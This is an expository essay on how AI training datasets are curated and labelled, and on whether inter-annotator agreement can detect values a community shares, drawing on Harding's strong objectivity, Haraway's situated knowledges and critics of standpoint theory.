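# Strong objectivity and the curation of AI training data: can a research community detect the values it shares?

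## How datasets are built and what "neutral" means there

A dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to train or test a machine-learning model. Curating one means choosing the examples, sorting them into categories and labelling them. Curators often present the result as neutral, and the field encourages this by calling the labels that developers treat as correct "ground truth". The philosopher Sandra Harding, who proposed a stricter standard called "strong objectivity", argued that ordinary scientific checks catch the values on which researchers differ but miss those a whole community holds. Whether that happens with datasets depends on how people make them and where they have to make choices.

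Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the phrase "ground truth" to remote sensing in the 1960s, where one definition was information measured directly at ground level, as opposed to an interpretation of remote data. In machine learning, much of the ground truth is someone's interpretation of a picture or a sentence. Högberg and colleagues argue that a different team could always have built a different ground truth for the same task, and they want researchers to build several and compare them.

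### From a task to a file that others reuse

A dataset starts from a task, which *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) defines as a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs and an expected mapping between them, such as from speech to a transcript. Whoever sets the task has already decided that the input contains the answer and that the answer is worth having. Sometimes neither is clear. In GermEval, a 2020 competition, systems had to reproduce a ranking of students by IQ scores and grades using only short answers the students had written in German. A team could do every later step carefully without asking whether a few sentences contain that information.

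TIMIT, a speech dataset from 1988, contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, most of them Texas Instruments employees. The textbook chapter *Datasets* reports that 70% of the speakers were men and 91.7% were White. The makers cared about some kinds of variety and sorted speakers into eight American dialect regions. They also recorded a few people with foreign accents or with speech or hearing abnormalities, but left them off the disc, in effect applying a rule about whose speech to include.

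For language models, which learn largely from web pages, the inclusion rule is usually a quality filter, meaning a rule or classifier that decides which text enters the training corpus. A rule might drop pages that are very short or full of symbols. A classifier keeps pages that resemble text its developers already consider good. *Oasis* (2023), which describes a curation system, gives Wikipedia as an example of such text. The developers' preferences are sometimes easy to see. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline whose developers found that the usual rules removed too much technical writing. They dropped five rules, reset the thresholds of three more, and let pages on mathematics, science and programming skip the rule stage, though other pages, such as poems and recipes, still have to pass it.

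Then someone has to choose the categories. Högberg and colleagues describe a project that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types, with 74% accuracy. The team then assigned the same pixels to 5 coarser classes, and a newly trained model reached 92%. Which scheme is correct depends on what it is for. Planners choosing where to land a rover, for example, would need to know which differences in terrain affect the rover.

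A much older dataset went from three categories to two. In 1987 the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive at the University of California, Irvine, added descriptions of 8,124 hypothetical mushrooms from 23 species, based on an Audubon Society field guide. Its documentation, *Mushroom* (1987), describes each species as definitely edible, definitely poisonous, or "of unknown edibility and not recommended". Whoever prepared the data grouped the unknown species with the poisonous ones, so the file has only the labels "edible" and "poisonous".

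Categories need labelling instructions, and these contain decisions that look routine. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on label quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. Teams treat many of the decisions the paper lists as defaults and never write them down. One interviewee had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotyping, and the team had to decide how much text each label should cover. Labellers agreed more easily on longer passages, but a sexual insinuation made three times in an exchange could then count only once. The interviewee pointed out that repetition is part of how an insinuation influences a listener.

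The people who assign the labels are called annotators. They may be experts or crowdworkers on an online labour market. About 49,000 crowdworkers from 167 countries labelled the pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection. AI systems now do some of this work too. Annotators also produce preference data by marking which of two answers from a model is better, and developers use those judgments to train the model.

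Annotators disagree, but many uses of the data require one label per item, so dataset builders usually take a majority vote. If three of five annotators call a remark rude, the published label is "rude" and the other two opinions disappear. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets and found that majority voting was the most common way of merging labels. A probabilistic method was reported instead for only three datasets. Dataset builders also have to choose how large a majority to require. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed ImageNet's original procedure to build a new set of test images, different agreement thresholds gave vastly different datasets, according to Paullada and colleagues. Every model did worse on the new images, by a margin that *Datasets* equates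 with about five years of progress.

Finally, the team publishes the dataset and decides how much to record about how it was made. Some datasets become benchmarks, which are fixed datasets with a score that researchers use to compare models. Thousands of people who didn't help make them then depend on notes that may leave out a lot. The exact steps used to build MNIST, a famous 1998 set of handwritten digits, were lost for about twenty years until two researchers worked them out by matching images.

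The mushroom data is worse, because nobody can undo the merger using the file alone. The file does not show which entries came from species of unknown edibility, and it does not name the species. The original documentation mentions the merger, but KEEL's *Mushroom data set*, a copy in another archive, describes each species only as edible or poisonous. The same page lists the origin of the data as "Real world" but describes the samples as hypothetical.

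### What agreement between annotators can certify

Teams that collect several labels per item usually report how often the annotators agreed. A bare percentage flatters them. Suppose 95% of the sentences in some collection are statements and two annotators hand out labels at random, in that proportion. They will agree on 90.5% of the sentences. The example comes from a survey by Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, and the standard correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

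κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a worked example from the same survey, two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and they agree on 70. One annotator uses "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times, so by chance both would choose "statement" with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Both would choose "request" with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

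James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that researchers describe ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" and "substantial" but do not all accept the same cut-offs. Teams still rely on kappa. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on passages in news articles that trigger cognitive biases, reports kappas from 0.23 to 0.63 depending on the bias, and treats the agreement between its two annotators as the practical ceiling for any model.

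A high kappa indicates reliability, meaning that the annotators understood the instructions in much the same way and would probably label the next batch the same way too. It does not establish validity, which is whether the labels capture what they are supposed to capture. Artstein and Poesio warn that two observers "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". Kappa cannot detect this, because an assumption that leads both annotators to the same label adds to observed agreement exactly as a correct reading would. James makes the related point that uniform groups of experts may agree closely while amplifying the biases they share.

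*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares an AI judge, a model that rates the output of other models, with two panels of human annotators who had rated the same items. Both panels were internally consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83, but the judge's ratings agreed strongly with one panel's and were uncorrelated with the other's. The result comes from a single dataset and the cause of the split is unknown, so attributing it to the panels' values would be a stretch. Still, a team that had hired only one of the panels would have seen a respectable reliability score and no sign that another panel could rate the same items differently.

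Several of the practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed acknowledged that high agreement among annotators does not imply correct labels. They aimed for high agreement anyway because they felt that outsiders would not otherwise accept their data as valid.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

People who call a dataset neutral may mean that no values went into it, that it is even-handed between groups, or that a fixed procedure produced it.

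Freedom from all values is the most demanding of these, and probably no dataset has it. In *The Myth of Objective Data*, Feinberg recalls a student who designed a scheme for describing socks. To stay objective, the student allowed only measurable attributes, such as thickness in millimetres and the circumference of the ankle opening, and left out how the socks might feel on the skin. Feinberg replies that preferring an attribute because it is countable is itself a subjective decision, and that here it produced a useless piece of data. The argument applies to anything people build for a purpose, because someone has to decide what is worth recording. Saying that a dataset contains values is therefore a rather weak criticism. A critic needs to name the value and identify someone who would reasonably have chosen otherwise.

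Dataset builders often use "neutral" to mean that they followed a fixed procedure. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) lists "neutral filtering" among the principles behind its web dataset. It explains that the pipeline uses no machine-learned filters except to identify a page's language, because such filters can introduce or amplify biases. The same pipeline starts with a blocklist of adult sites. A fixed rule is useful because other people can read it, rerun it and argue with it. But someone still has to write it, and *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of a filter for image and text data, concludes that filtering inevitably involves judgement calls.

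A dataset can easily be neutral in one of these senses and fail in another:

- Falcon's web text came out of a fixed procedure, and the blocklist expresses a value about what a model should read.
- A rule that excludes every speaker with a foreign accent can be perfectly fixed, and it is not even-handed.
- A speech collection with equal numbers from each dialect region is even-handed between regions, and it rests on the value judgment that small regions deserve as much weight as large ones.
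- If a disk failure wiped out half of the women's recordings, the remaining data would be lopsided even though the loss expressed nobody's values.

Many faults in datasets, like the disk failure, have nothing to do with values. Filing the unknown mushroom species under "poisonous" does express a value, roughly that eating a bad mushroom is much worse than passing up a good one. A toxicologist who wanted to know which features go with actual poison would sort the species differently. Few foragers would dispute that value judgment, which may be why nobody felt a need to defend it. It is a small, harmless example of a shared assumption, a belief or value that nearly all members of a community hold and therefore rarely state or test.

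Marking a deadly species as edible would be a factual error, and anyone with the field guide could correct it. Such errors are common. Klie and colleagues cite estimates that 6.1% of labels are wrong in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, a dataset for recognising names in text, and 23.9% in TACRED, which covers relations between the people and things a text mentions. Harvey and colleagues similarly count it as an error when an annotator fails to follow the instructions. A value in the instructions differs from these errors because the more careful annotators are, the more faithfully they reproduce it.

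A sample is unrepresentative when it does not resemble the population to which people apply it. Counting will often show the mismatch, but a value can also lie behind it, and the figures for TIMIT do not show whether its makers thought other voices mattered less or simply recorded whoever was in the building. The problem is plainer in the 1987 mushroom data. Wagner, Heider and Hattab (2021), in *Mushroom data creation, curation, and simulation to support classification tasks*, object that its 23 species from two closely related families cannot stand for mushrooms in general, and they find that smell alone is nearly enough to predict the label. They built a successor with 173 species from 23 families but kept the old pair of labels so that the two datasets would be comparable. As a result, mushrooms of unknown edibility are again counted as poisonous in the archive's entry for the new file,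 UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Secondary Mushroom Dataset* (2023).

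## Harding's strong objectivity and Haraway's situated knowledges

The people who check the mushroom labels are unlikely to question the value behind them, because they share it. Harding thought much of science was in the same position, but with far more damaging values.

*Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology* (Harding, 1993) starts from a puzzle about biology and the social sciences. Feminist researchers had found sexist assumptions throughout work whose authors considered it value-free. By the usual standard, the feminist researchers' open political aim should have made their own research worse, yet Harding judges their results less distorted than the ones they criticised.

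Many of these researchers blame carelessness for the problem. They think sexist science is bad science, and that scientists would get rid of it by following their existing methods more strictly. Harding calls this view "spontaneous feminist empiricism". She accepts that carelessness is part of the explanation, but argues that the methods themselves also have a gap, which extra care does not close.

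### The argument in steps

Harding's argument for the gap, and for what to do about it, has six steps:

1. Beliefs that nearly everyone in a culture holds act as evidence at every stage of research. They influence which problems scientists select, how they design a study, how they sort the data, when they decide to stop and what they report.
2. The ordinary check on a researcher's values is for other people to repeat the work. If the results change with the observer, the observer's values stand out against whatever stayed the same.
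3. This exposes only the values that differ among people whom the scientific community regards as competent.
4. A value that all of those people hold therefore passes every check and ends up in the results.
5. The checks also begin late. On the conventional view, scientific method covers the testing of a hypothesis that someone has already formulated. It has no rules for choosing the problem or defining the concepts, so values in those choices escape testing altogether.
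6. Scientists therefore need to study themselves and their community as critically as they study anything else, and they have to start from the lives of people whom the community has marginalised.

The claim that beliefs act as evidence is probably the least obvious. Data rarely support only one conclusion, so researchers choose among conclusions partly by what they already believe, and people attribute to the data some of the support that came from those beliefs. Harding takes this point partly from the philosopher Helen Longino, who used it to revise empiricism.

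The sociologist Dorothy Smith gives an example. Women did most of the work of looking after bodies, including those of children, old people and men, which left men in the ruling groups free to spend their time on abstract ideas. The better women did this work, the less it looked like work to those men. Harding finds the same effect among sociobiologists, who treated women's altruism as a natural trait, and among Marxists who wrote about working-class labour but were reluctant to ask who did the housework. Suppose a researcher who didn't think of housework as labour counted the hours a town worked in a week. Even if the count was careful and a second researcher repeated it and got the same total, both could have left out all the housework.

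Repeating a study helps more when the people who repeat it differ from the original researchers. Harding imagines a scientific community that excludes all African Americans and women of every race, in a culture without strong critics of racism and sexism. Its members benefit from both, whether or not they mean to, and it is hard to believe that they would identify racist and sexist values in one another's work. In *After Mr. Nowhere*, Harding (2015) says of the same situation that science has only "weak objectivity" when everyone with the standing to repeat an observation shares the discriminatory values of the people who made it, even though the replications would all succeed. In a note to the 1993 essay, Harding concedes that even this picture is idealised, because fraud, carelessness and unconscious bias sometimes get through too.

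The argument so far needs no special view of gender or oppression. It is close to the general point that an experiment cannot reveal the effect of something that is the same on both sides of the comparison. That seems right, but it establishes only that a whole class of assumptions could pass unnoticed, not that any particular dataset contains one.

Harding's more ambitious task is to say where a community should look for help in noticing the assumptions it shares. Anyone sufficiently different might notice them, and Harding allows that this includes people in other times, other places or other groups within the same society. But a scientist working now cannot consult later generations. Harding is also impatient with the idea that researchers should wait for a social movement to reveal their assumptions, and wants a method that deliberately uses differences in social position.

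Harding's main reason for starting with marginalised people is that what people do all day limits what they can understand, and those at the top of a society are badly placed to ask critical questions about beliefs they have never had to examine. The 2015 essay adds that vulnerable groups neither designed nor maintained the dominant ways of thinking. Nobody completely escapes those ways of thinking, but Harding holds that a small degree of freedom from them is enough to begin with.

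How much this helps may depend on the subject. Harding extends the argument to the natural sciences because, she argues, scientists approach even rocks and planets through inherited meanings. But it is much easier to see what marginalised lives would add to a dataset of insults than to one of Martian terrain.

Harding calls this self-examination "strong reflexivity". It requires scientists to explain their own beliefs, both those they consider true and those they have given up, by the same kinds of social causes they use to explain other people's. If a team building a dataset took this seriously, it would also study the people who wrote the categories. It would need to go well beyond a sentence listing their backgrounds and ask whom they consulted and why certain distinctions seemed obvious to them.

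### What Harding denies

Harding argues that marginalised lives provide the problems and the research agendas, "not the solutions", so she isn't claiming that oppressed people know best. The answers often lie elsewhere, for instance in the beliefs and activities of the people who make policy. An applicant's experience might lead a researcher to ask why a welfare office turns so many people away, but the answer might be in the office's budget. In Harding's view, research must start from marginalised lives to produce the most objective account, but a researcher who starts there can still get things wrong.

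A researcher doesn't have to belong to a marginalised group to reason from its standpoint. Harding points out that Hegel was not a slave, although he argued that people could understand the relation of master and slave better from the slave's side. Marx and Engels were not proletarians either. Membership also isn't enough, since women have to learn feminist thought just as men do. Standpoint theorists therefore treat a standpoint as something people have to achieve.

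Harding requires members of dominant groups to listen to marginalised people, learn their history, take risks for their causes, and examine their own part in marginalising them. She also quotes the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who wants Black women at the centre of Black feminist thought, with other groups as partners in developing it. A researcher can't treat one life as representative, because women's lives differ and their interests often conflict. Harding therefore expects accounts that start from those lives to contradict one another.

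Third, Harding denies that all values harm research equally. The usual standard of objectivity is too narrow in practice, because it removes only the values on which researchers differ, and too broad in its ambition, because it aims to remove helpful values along with harmful ones. Harding claims that values which advance democracy have systematically led to less distorted beliefs.

Harding supports the general point with an argument borrowed from the historian Robert Proctor. Guns designed by nationalists still hit their targets, and a drug can work even if its makers only wanted money. These examples show that a value can motivate research without spoiling it. They don't show that democratic values improve research, since one of them is about militarism. Harding grants that some values make research less reliable and that research in the cause of social justice is not always objective,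 so the case for any particular value has to rest on evidence of how it has affected research.

Harding (1995), in *Strong objectivity*, calls neutrality an obstacle to objectivity wherever distorting values have already shaped a project. A rule against bringing values into research looks even-handed, but when the accepted concepts already contain a value, only their critics seem to be bringing one in, so the rule excludes the critics and leaves the concepts unchanged.

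Harding can give up neutrality without accepting relativism, the view that each group's beliefs are true for that group. Sexist and feminist accounts of the same facts usually can't both be right, just as the earth can't be both flat and round. Harding keeps one part of the older idea of objectivity, fairness to the evidence and to one's severest critics.

In the 1993 essay, Harding also considers a compromise that would keep value-free results as the goal and treat starting from marginalised lives as a better method of reaching it. She finds this attractive but rejects it, because it would be odd to tell researchers to rely on political values while they work and then to announce that the results contain none. The results will still reflect the thought of their time, including assumptions that later generations will point out. A dataset that met Harding's standard would therefore still contain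 values. Its makers could say only that they had looked for those values by starting from marginalised lives, which most teams don't do.

The programme also has a political purpose. In *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, Harding presents it as a way to produce science for social justice movements as well as more reliable science. A reader can accept the argument about undetected values without sharing that purpose, but then needs another reason to accept the advice about where to start research.

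### Haraway and the god trick

Donna Haraway, a historian of science with a background in biology, had reached similar conclusions in a different way. Her essay *Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988) began as a commentary on an earlier book by Harding, *The Science Question in Feminism*, at a philosophy meeting in 1987.

Haraway describes feminists as caught between two positions. Some scholars treated scientific claims as moves in a struggle for power and talk of objectivity as a way to win it. This view helped feminists criticize hostile science, but it left them with no grounds for calling their own accounts better. Others held on to objectivity and to the idea that scientists describe a real world. Haraway wanted to admit that all knowledge has a history and still insist on faithful accounts of that world.

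The essay criticises what Haraway calls the "god trick" of seeing everything from nowhere. One of her examples is a book marking the centenary of the National Geographic Society, which contains colour pictures of the outer planets, reassembled from digital signals and enhanced, and pictures of T cells, taken with lasers and electron microscopes. Each picture depends on a particular instrument and on choices about what to bring out, though readers feel that they are simply looking at a planet or a cell. What living eyes see also depends on how they work. Haraway recalls walking with dogs and wondering how the world looks to an animal with few retinal cells for colour and a large part of its brain devoted to smell.

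From this Haraway concludes that "only partial perspective promises objective vision". The reasoning behind this apparent paradox is about responsibility. If someone tells others where they looked from and with what instrument, others can ask what that position hides. Haraway calls claims made as if from nowhere "irresponsible", meaning literally that nobody can be called on to answer for them.

By this test, the term "ground truth" has become less apt, because it once meant a reading taken at a particular location in the field and now also covers labels decided by majority vote, which usually can't be traced to any particular standpoint. Users of the dataset see a comment labeled "offensive" but cannot tell who found it offensive or in what social setting.

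Haraway criticizes relativism just as strongly, describing it as a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally. If every position is equally good, nobody has to defend their own. She therefore treats relativism and the view from nowhere as versions of the same trick.

Like Harding, Haraway prefers to look from below. She thinks people without power have a decent chance of seeing through the god trick because it has been used on them. But their positions are not "innocent", and people should examine and criticise them like any others. Seeing from below takes skill, even for the less powerful themselves, because people do not automatically understand their own situation. Haraway also warns against romanticising the less powerful, and against outsiders who claim to see through their eyes.

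### Where they part

Harding and Haraway agree on much. Harding opens her 1993 essay with Haraway's statement that "Feminist objectivity means quite simply situated knowledges", and adopts her phrase "god trick". Their differences matter most to someone who wants a procedure.

Harding offers a method, or at least the start of one, which she calls a "logic of discovery". It begins with marginalised lives and uses them to generate questions. Haraway had already rejected the phrase. She thinks a good account of the world comes from a "conversation" between parties with unequal power, and that no doctrine guarantees the conversation will go well.

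Harding and Haraway disagree partly because they use "discovery" differently. Harding means the early part of research, when people choose problems and concepts, whereas Haraway means the idea, which she rejects, that the world is passive until somebody uncovers it. Haraway also wants researchers to treat whatever they study as an active participant that may surprise or fool them. Her model is Coyote, the trickster of Native American stories from the Southwest. This is a strange way to think about electrons but a fairly natural way to think about people whose comments end up in a dataset, since they could say what they meant if anyone asked.

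Harding and Haraway also differ in how far they trust political movements. Harding credits movements for social change with many of the improvements in science. Haraway agrees but wishes Harding had spent more time remembering that social and scientific revolutions have not always freed people, and she mentions the military as a case to consider. Their disagreement over whether there is a single feminist standpoint had mostly ended by 1993. Haraway denied that there was one, because people differ along too many dimensions, and Harding insists in her later essay on many conflicting starting points.

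### Two hundred comments

An invented example shows how the argument applies to labelling, and why teams don't answer it when they report agreement scores. Two annotators label the same 200 comments as offensive or inoffensive. They agree that 40 are offensive and 150 are inoffensive. Of the other 10, each marks a different five as offensive.

The annotators agree on 190 comments, or 95%. Each uses the label "offensive" 45 times, so chance agreement is 0.225² + 0.775², or about 0.651. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.651), or 0.86, which most teams would be happy with. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a study of how machine-learning papers report their labelled data, explains that the standard approach treats people as instruments. Here the two sets of readings nearly match.

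But 30 of the 40 comments are in a dialect whose speakers read them as friendly. Perhaps a word that outsiders hear as an insult is an ordinary greeting in that dialect. Neither annotator speaks it, and both assume that the words mean what they mean in their own dialects. The second annotator provides the kind of repeat observation that ordinary science relies on, and it confirms the first annotator's labels on all 30.

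A conscientious team would usually discuss the 10 comments on which the annotators disagreed and clarify the instructions. If that settled all 10, kappa would rise to 1, but nobody would have had a reason to look at the 30.

Now the team hires a third annotator, who speaks the dialect. This person marks the 30 comments as inoffensive and otherwise gives the same labels as the first annotator.

| Pair of annotators | Comments on which they agree | Chance agreement | Kappa |
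|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 190 of 200 | 0.651 | 0.86 |
| First and third | 170 of 200 | 0.734 | 0.44 |
| Second and third | 160 of 200 | 0.734 | 0.25 |

Anyone who looks at the pairs can now easily see a difference that was invisible before, but it disappears again when the team merges the labels by majority vote. All 30 comments are still labelled offensive, by two votes to one. The third annotator's votes settle the 10 split comments, always in the first annotator's favour, so the published file is identical to the first annotator's labels. It marks 45 comments as offensive, two-thirds of them in the dialect. The third annotator has also made the agreement figures look worse, so a manager who judged annotators by agreement might well let that annotator go.

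Suppose instead that two speakers of the dialect replaced the whole panel, labelled the 30 friendly comments inoffensive, and otherwise labelled just as the original pair did. They would also agree on 190 comments. But each would call only 15 comments offensive, and the rarity of that label would raise chance agreement to about 0.861 and lower kappa to 0.64. A team that chose the panel with the higher kappa would pick the one that called the friendly comments offensive, even though the annotators within each panel disagreed equally often.

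The drop in kappa from 0.86 to 0.44 shows that the annotators differ, but a careless annotator, or one who misunderstood the instructions, could produce the same number. The disputed comments help to rule that out, because they are all in one dialect, and careless mistakes would be scattered across the collection. Two competent people have read the same words differently, and kappa does not show who is right.

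Deciding what the label is for would settle the disagreement. If "offensive" means offensive to the people in the conversation, speakers of the dialect have the better evidence, and the first two annotators made a factual mistake 30 times. If it means offensive to the general public, the first two may have labeled the remarks accurately, but the team would then have to explain why the public's reaction should decide what speakers of the dialect may write to each other. Whoever wrote "offensive" into the instructions without saying to whom more or less settled the matter before anyone had measured agreement.

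On Harding's account, the third annotator has contributed a question that the team still has to answer. Haraway's warning about innocence also applies, because the third annotator is only one speaker of the dialect. Other speakers might dislike the word, or recognise a few of the 30 comments as cruel remarks in a friendly tone, so the team should question all three annotators' readings.

The question also has to reach people who can act on it. Harding notes that standpoint theory works only where barriers between groups are not absolute, so that some marginalised people can observe what those at the centre do, and some can get their attention. A labelling website that showed one comment at a time with two buttons underneath would meet neither condition, and the third annotator could label 30 comments "inoffensive" without ever having a chance to ask what the word meant.

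### How the argument reached data science

Writers on data first used these ideas to argue against neutrality in general. In *Data Science as Political Action*, Green (2018) answers data scientists who say that taking political stances isn't their job. Citing Harding and Haraway, Green argues that scientists' backgrounds and interests always influence their work, and that the scientific method cannot detect the values that shape a problem in the first place. Green imagines one society in a desert and another in the tundra. The desert scientists learn a great deal about evaporation and little about ice, and the tundra scientists learn the reverse, although both groups follow every rule of objective research.

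Green's main case is software that predicts where crime will occur. Many critics say that its training data reflect heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods. Green asks the prior question of what counts as crime. According to figures Green cites, employers who withhold wages they owe take more than all other thieves combined, but the police seldom pursue them, so wage theft hardly comes up in discussions of predictive policing. Even if every record in a crime dataset were accurate, the omission would remain. This example illustrates Harding's point about problems and concepts in a form that a data scientist could check.

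Green also concludes that trying to be neutral is conservative because it preserves the status quo. Harding's argument about shared values does not establish this by itself, because it concerns whether the research is right, not what political effects it has. Someone could accept either claim and doubt the other.

In 2020 Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein published *Data Feminism*, a book with seven principles for examining and challenging unequal power in data science. In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) restated the principles for AI research and suggested two more, on environmental impact and consent.

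The book was one of the sources for Leavy, Siapera and O'Sullivan (2021), in *Ethical data curation for AI*, who applied feminist theories of knowledge, together with critical theories of race, to curation itself. They look at sampling, at the choice of features and at annotation, and propose four principles. Curators should:

- examine whose perspectives the data contain;
- recognise that the way they represent knowledge helps to create social concepts;
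- analyse the theories behind their categories, especially categories of identity;
- include knowledge from groups that others have treated as subordinate.

Leavy and colleagues say they want to question the power structures behind data rather than deal with particular instances of bias. Their four principles are therefore broad, and a team could sincerely endorse them all and still label the 30 friendly comments as offensive. The team could also easily satisfy the principle about including more knowledge while missing Harding's point. It could rebalance the collection by adding another thousand comments in the dialect and send them to the same two annotators. Although it would then have more data from a marginalised group, it would still face the same question about what "offensive" means.

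A group at the University of Kassel tried to turn the theory into exercises. According to the university's page for one workshop, *CritML Workshop at CHItaly 2021*, computer scientists have good tools for improving accuracy but still struggle with systemic bias, which critical theorists have learned to trace. Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023), in *Feminist epistemology for machine learning systems design*, describe a series of workshops in 2021 that introduced one concept a day. For "situating", which comes from Haraway's situated knowledges, participants examined the standpoint of their own discipline and asked which communities they felt accountable to. In another exercise, they wrote stories from different perspectives to bring in missing viewpoints.

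Klumbytė and colleagues report that participants began to discuss justice instead of fairness. But the systems the participants designed were speculative, so the workshops could not test whether the exercises would change the categories or labels in a working dataset.

More recent work on language data and annotation draws on the same writers. *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025), a study with information and heritage professionals, cites both Haraway's 1988 essay and Harding's 1995 article. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), which treats annotation workshops as a feminist practice, cites Leavy and colleagues.

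Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) also applied the idea to annotators in *Label from Somewhere*. They asked 30 crowdworkers to judge the fairness of short texts and to say which parts of their identity or background had mattered to each judgment. The workers also highlighted the words that had influenced them and gave a brief reason. The task took them 32 minutes on average. Many of their explanations included details that a form asking for age and gender would have missed, and some workers acknowledged the limits of what they could judge or changed their minds. Some also found the exercise emotionally exposing.

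If the first two annotators had used this method on the 200 comments, one of them might have written that the dialect was unfamiliar. But that annotator might equally have explained with confidence why the word is an insult, since people often don't notice an assumption that everyone around them shares.

Harding called neutrality an obstacle, but she wanted to keep objectivity and make it stricter. Arzberger and colleagues, in summarising the theory, write instead that she recasts objectivity as obstructive. The distinction affects what a team should do with the workers' reflections. If objectivity is the obstacle, recording the reflections next to the labels may be enough. On Harding's view, they are evidence that the team should use to examine its own instructions and its choice of task.

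## Objections to standpoint theory and Longino's alternative

Someone could accept Harding's argument that scientists miss the values they share and still reject her advice about where to look for them, and most objections concern that advice. Critics doubt that one starting point can be better than another if all knowledge depends on the knower's social position, and they want evidence that Harding's starting point works.

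### Why one starting point should be better than another

Feminist critics of science objected to sexist bias but recommended research guided by feminist values, which seems inconsistent. The philosopher Louise Antony replied that not all bias is bad for knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, she argues that evidence alone never settles which theory to adopt, so researchers with no biases couldn't get started. She wants people to study which biases help and which mislead, and to reform scientific practice accordingly.

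Standpoint theorists face a harder version of the problem, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* attributes to Helen Longino and Susan Hekman. The theorists hold that all knowledge comes from some social position, and also that marginalised positions can give a less distorted view. Calling one view less distorted requires comparing it with others, but if the first claim is true, nobody can make that comparison from a neutral position. A theorist who compares views from her own position may simply be favouring it. If she doesn't compare them, she is left with the relativism that Harding and Haraway both reject. Pinnick (1994), in *Feminist Epistemology*, argued that Harding had not escaped relativism.

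An example by Terri Elliot, quoted in the same encyclopedia, suggests a solution. One person walks up to a building and sees an entrance. Another, who uses a wheelchair, sees a flight of stairs and no ramp. Her position makes her much more likely to notice that the ramp is missing, but once she mentions it, anyone can look and confirm it.

Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, gives a reply that fits this example. Scientists of most persuasions want a theory to fit the evidence, be coherent, agree with well-established knowledge and explain things. No theory can maximise all these qualities, so researchers must decide which matter most for a particular project. But they can judge results by these standards without claiming a view from nowhere. They might find that a standpoint helped in one project and made no difference in another. Wylie thinks this is all a standpoint theorist needs,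 and notes that people on every side of the debate reject the idea that marginalised people automatically know better.

Kukla (2006), in *Objectivity and perspective in empirical knowledge*, also questions the assumption that a good reason must be available to every rational person who meets the same evidence. For example, a fluent speaker can hear that a greeting is friendly, and it is friendly even if someone unfamiliar with the language can't hear that.

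These replies work best where people can check a finding without relying on the standpoint that produced it. They can easily confirm that the ramp is missing, but it may be harder to check whether a remark is offensive, because the people checking might have to use the sensibilities in dispute.

### The demand for evidence

Standpoint theorists say that comparison is possible, so critics can ask for results. *Fundamental Epistemology*, an essay on the website Butterflies and Wheels, treats as a hypothesis Harding's claim that research starting from women's lives will discover more about nature's regularities. It concludes that nobody has the data to test this, so anyone who cares about evidence should stay agnostic. It does not accept the histories that feminists offer in place of data, because a descriptive narrative can't establish that one method is better than another.

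The essay misreads Harding as saying that being a woman is enough to have the standpoint, a view she denied. But correcting this does not answer the demand for data. Kukla (2008) in effect accepts the demand, writing that for standpoint theorists, the question of which standpoints give the most objectivity in an inquiry is "always an empirical at least as much as a conceptual question". On this reading, Harding's advice rests on a hypothesis about where a community's blind spots are, which could be true in one field and false in another.

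Much of the evidence so far consists of individual cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises an archaeological example from Wylie and Lynn Hankinson Nelson, in which researchers who paid attention to gender studied netting, basketry and skeletal remains. Their work widened the range of evidence, and archaeologists re-examined some established hypotheses. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino similarly credits feminists with bringing new data into physical anthropology and the study of primates since the 1970s.

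These cases show that a different starting point can improve research, but not how often it does. A project that began from marginalised lives and found nothing new would probably not become a case study. The effect of the standpoint is also hard to separate from that of extra scrutiny, since anyone who went back to the baskets with a fresh interest might have found something. A fairer test would give the same dataset to several auditing teams with equal time and money. Some teams would begin by talking to the people the data describe, and the organisers would count the confirmable faults each team found.

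Axtell (2016), in *Objectivity Rehabilitated*, reports that Susan Haack counts standpoint theorists among "the new cynics", who in her view ask whether a community accepts a theory when they should ask whether the evidence warrants it. Haack and other critics also fear that feminists will suppress inconvenient truths. Defenders reply that they want more criticism from every side, and that this is incompatible with censorship.

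The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more specific safeguard, proposed by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Researchers may use their values, but not in a way that prevents them from discovering that those values rest on a mistake. Women who test the claim that women can't do mathematics have to assume that they themselves can, but they could still find out they were wrong if they let others check their calculations. This seems a good rule, but Haack could fairly ask how often people follow it.

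### Which groups, and by whose values

A team that wants to start from marginalised lives needs to know whose lives to start from. Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that no single inequality underlies all the others, and women of different races and classes experience sexism differently. A standpoint depends on shared experience, and an account of that experience can easily hide differences among the people who share it. Critics said that early accounts of "the standpoint of women" described the outlook of fairly privileged white women. Theorists can divide the standpoint into smaller ones, but a Black feminist standpoint also covers people who differ, and postmodernist critics saw no logical place to stop dividing.

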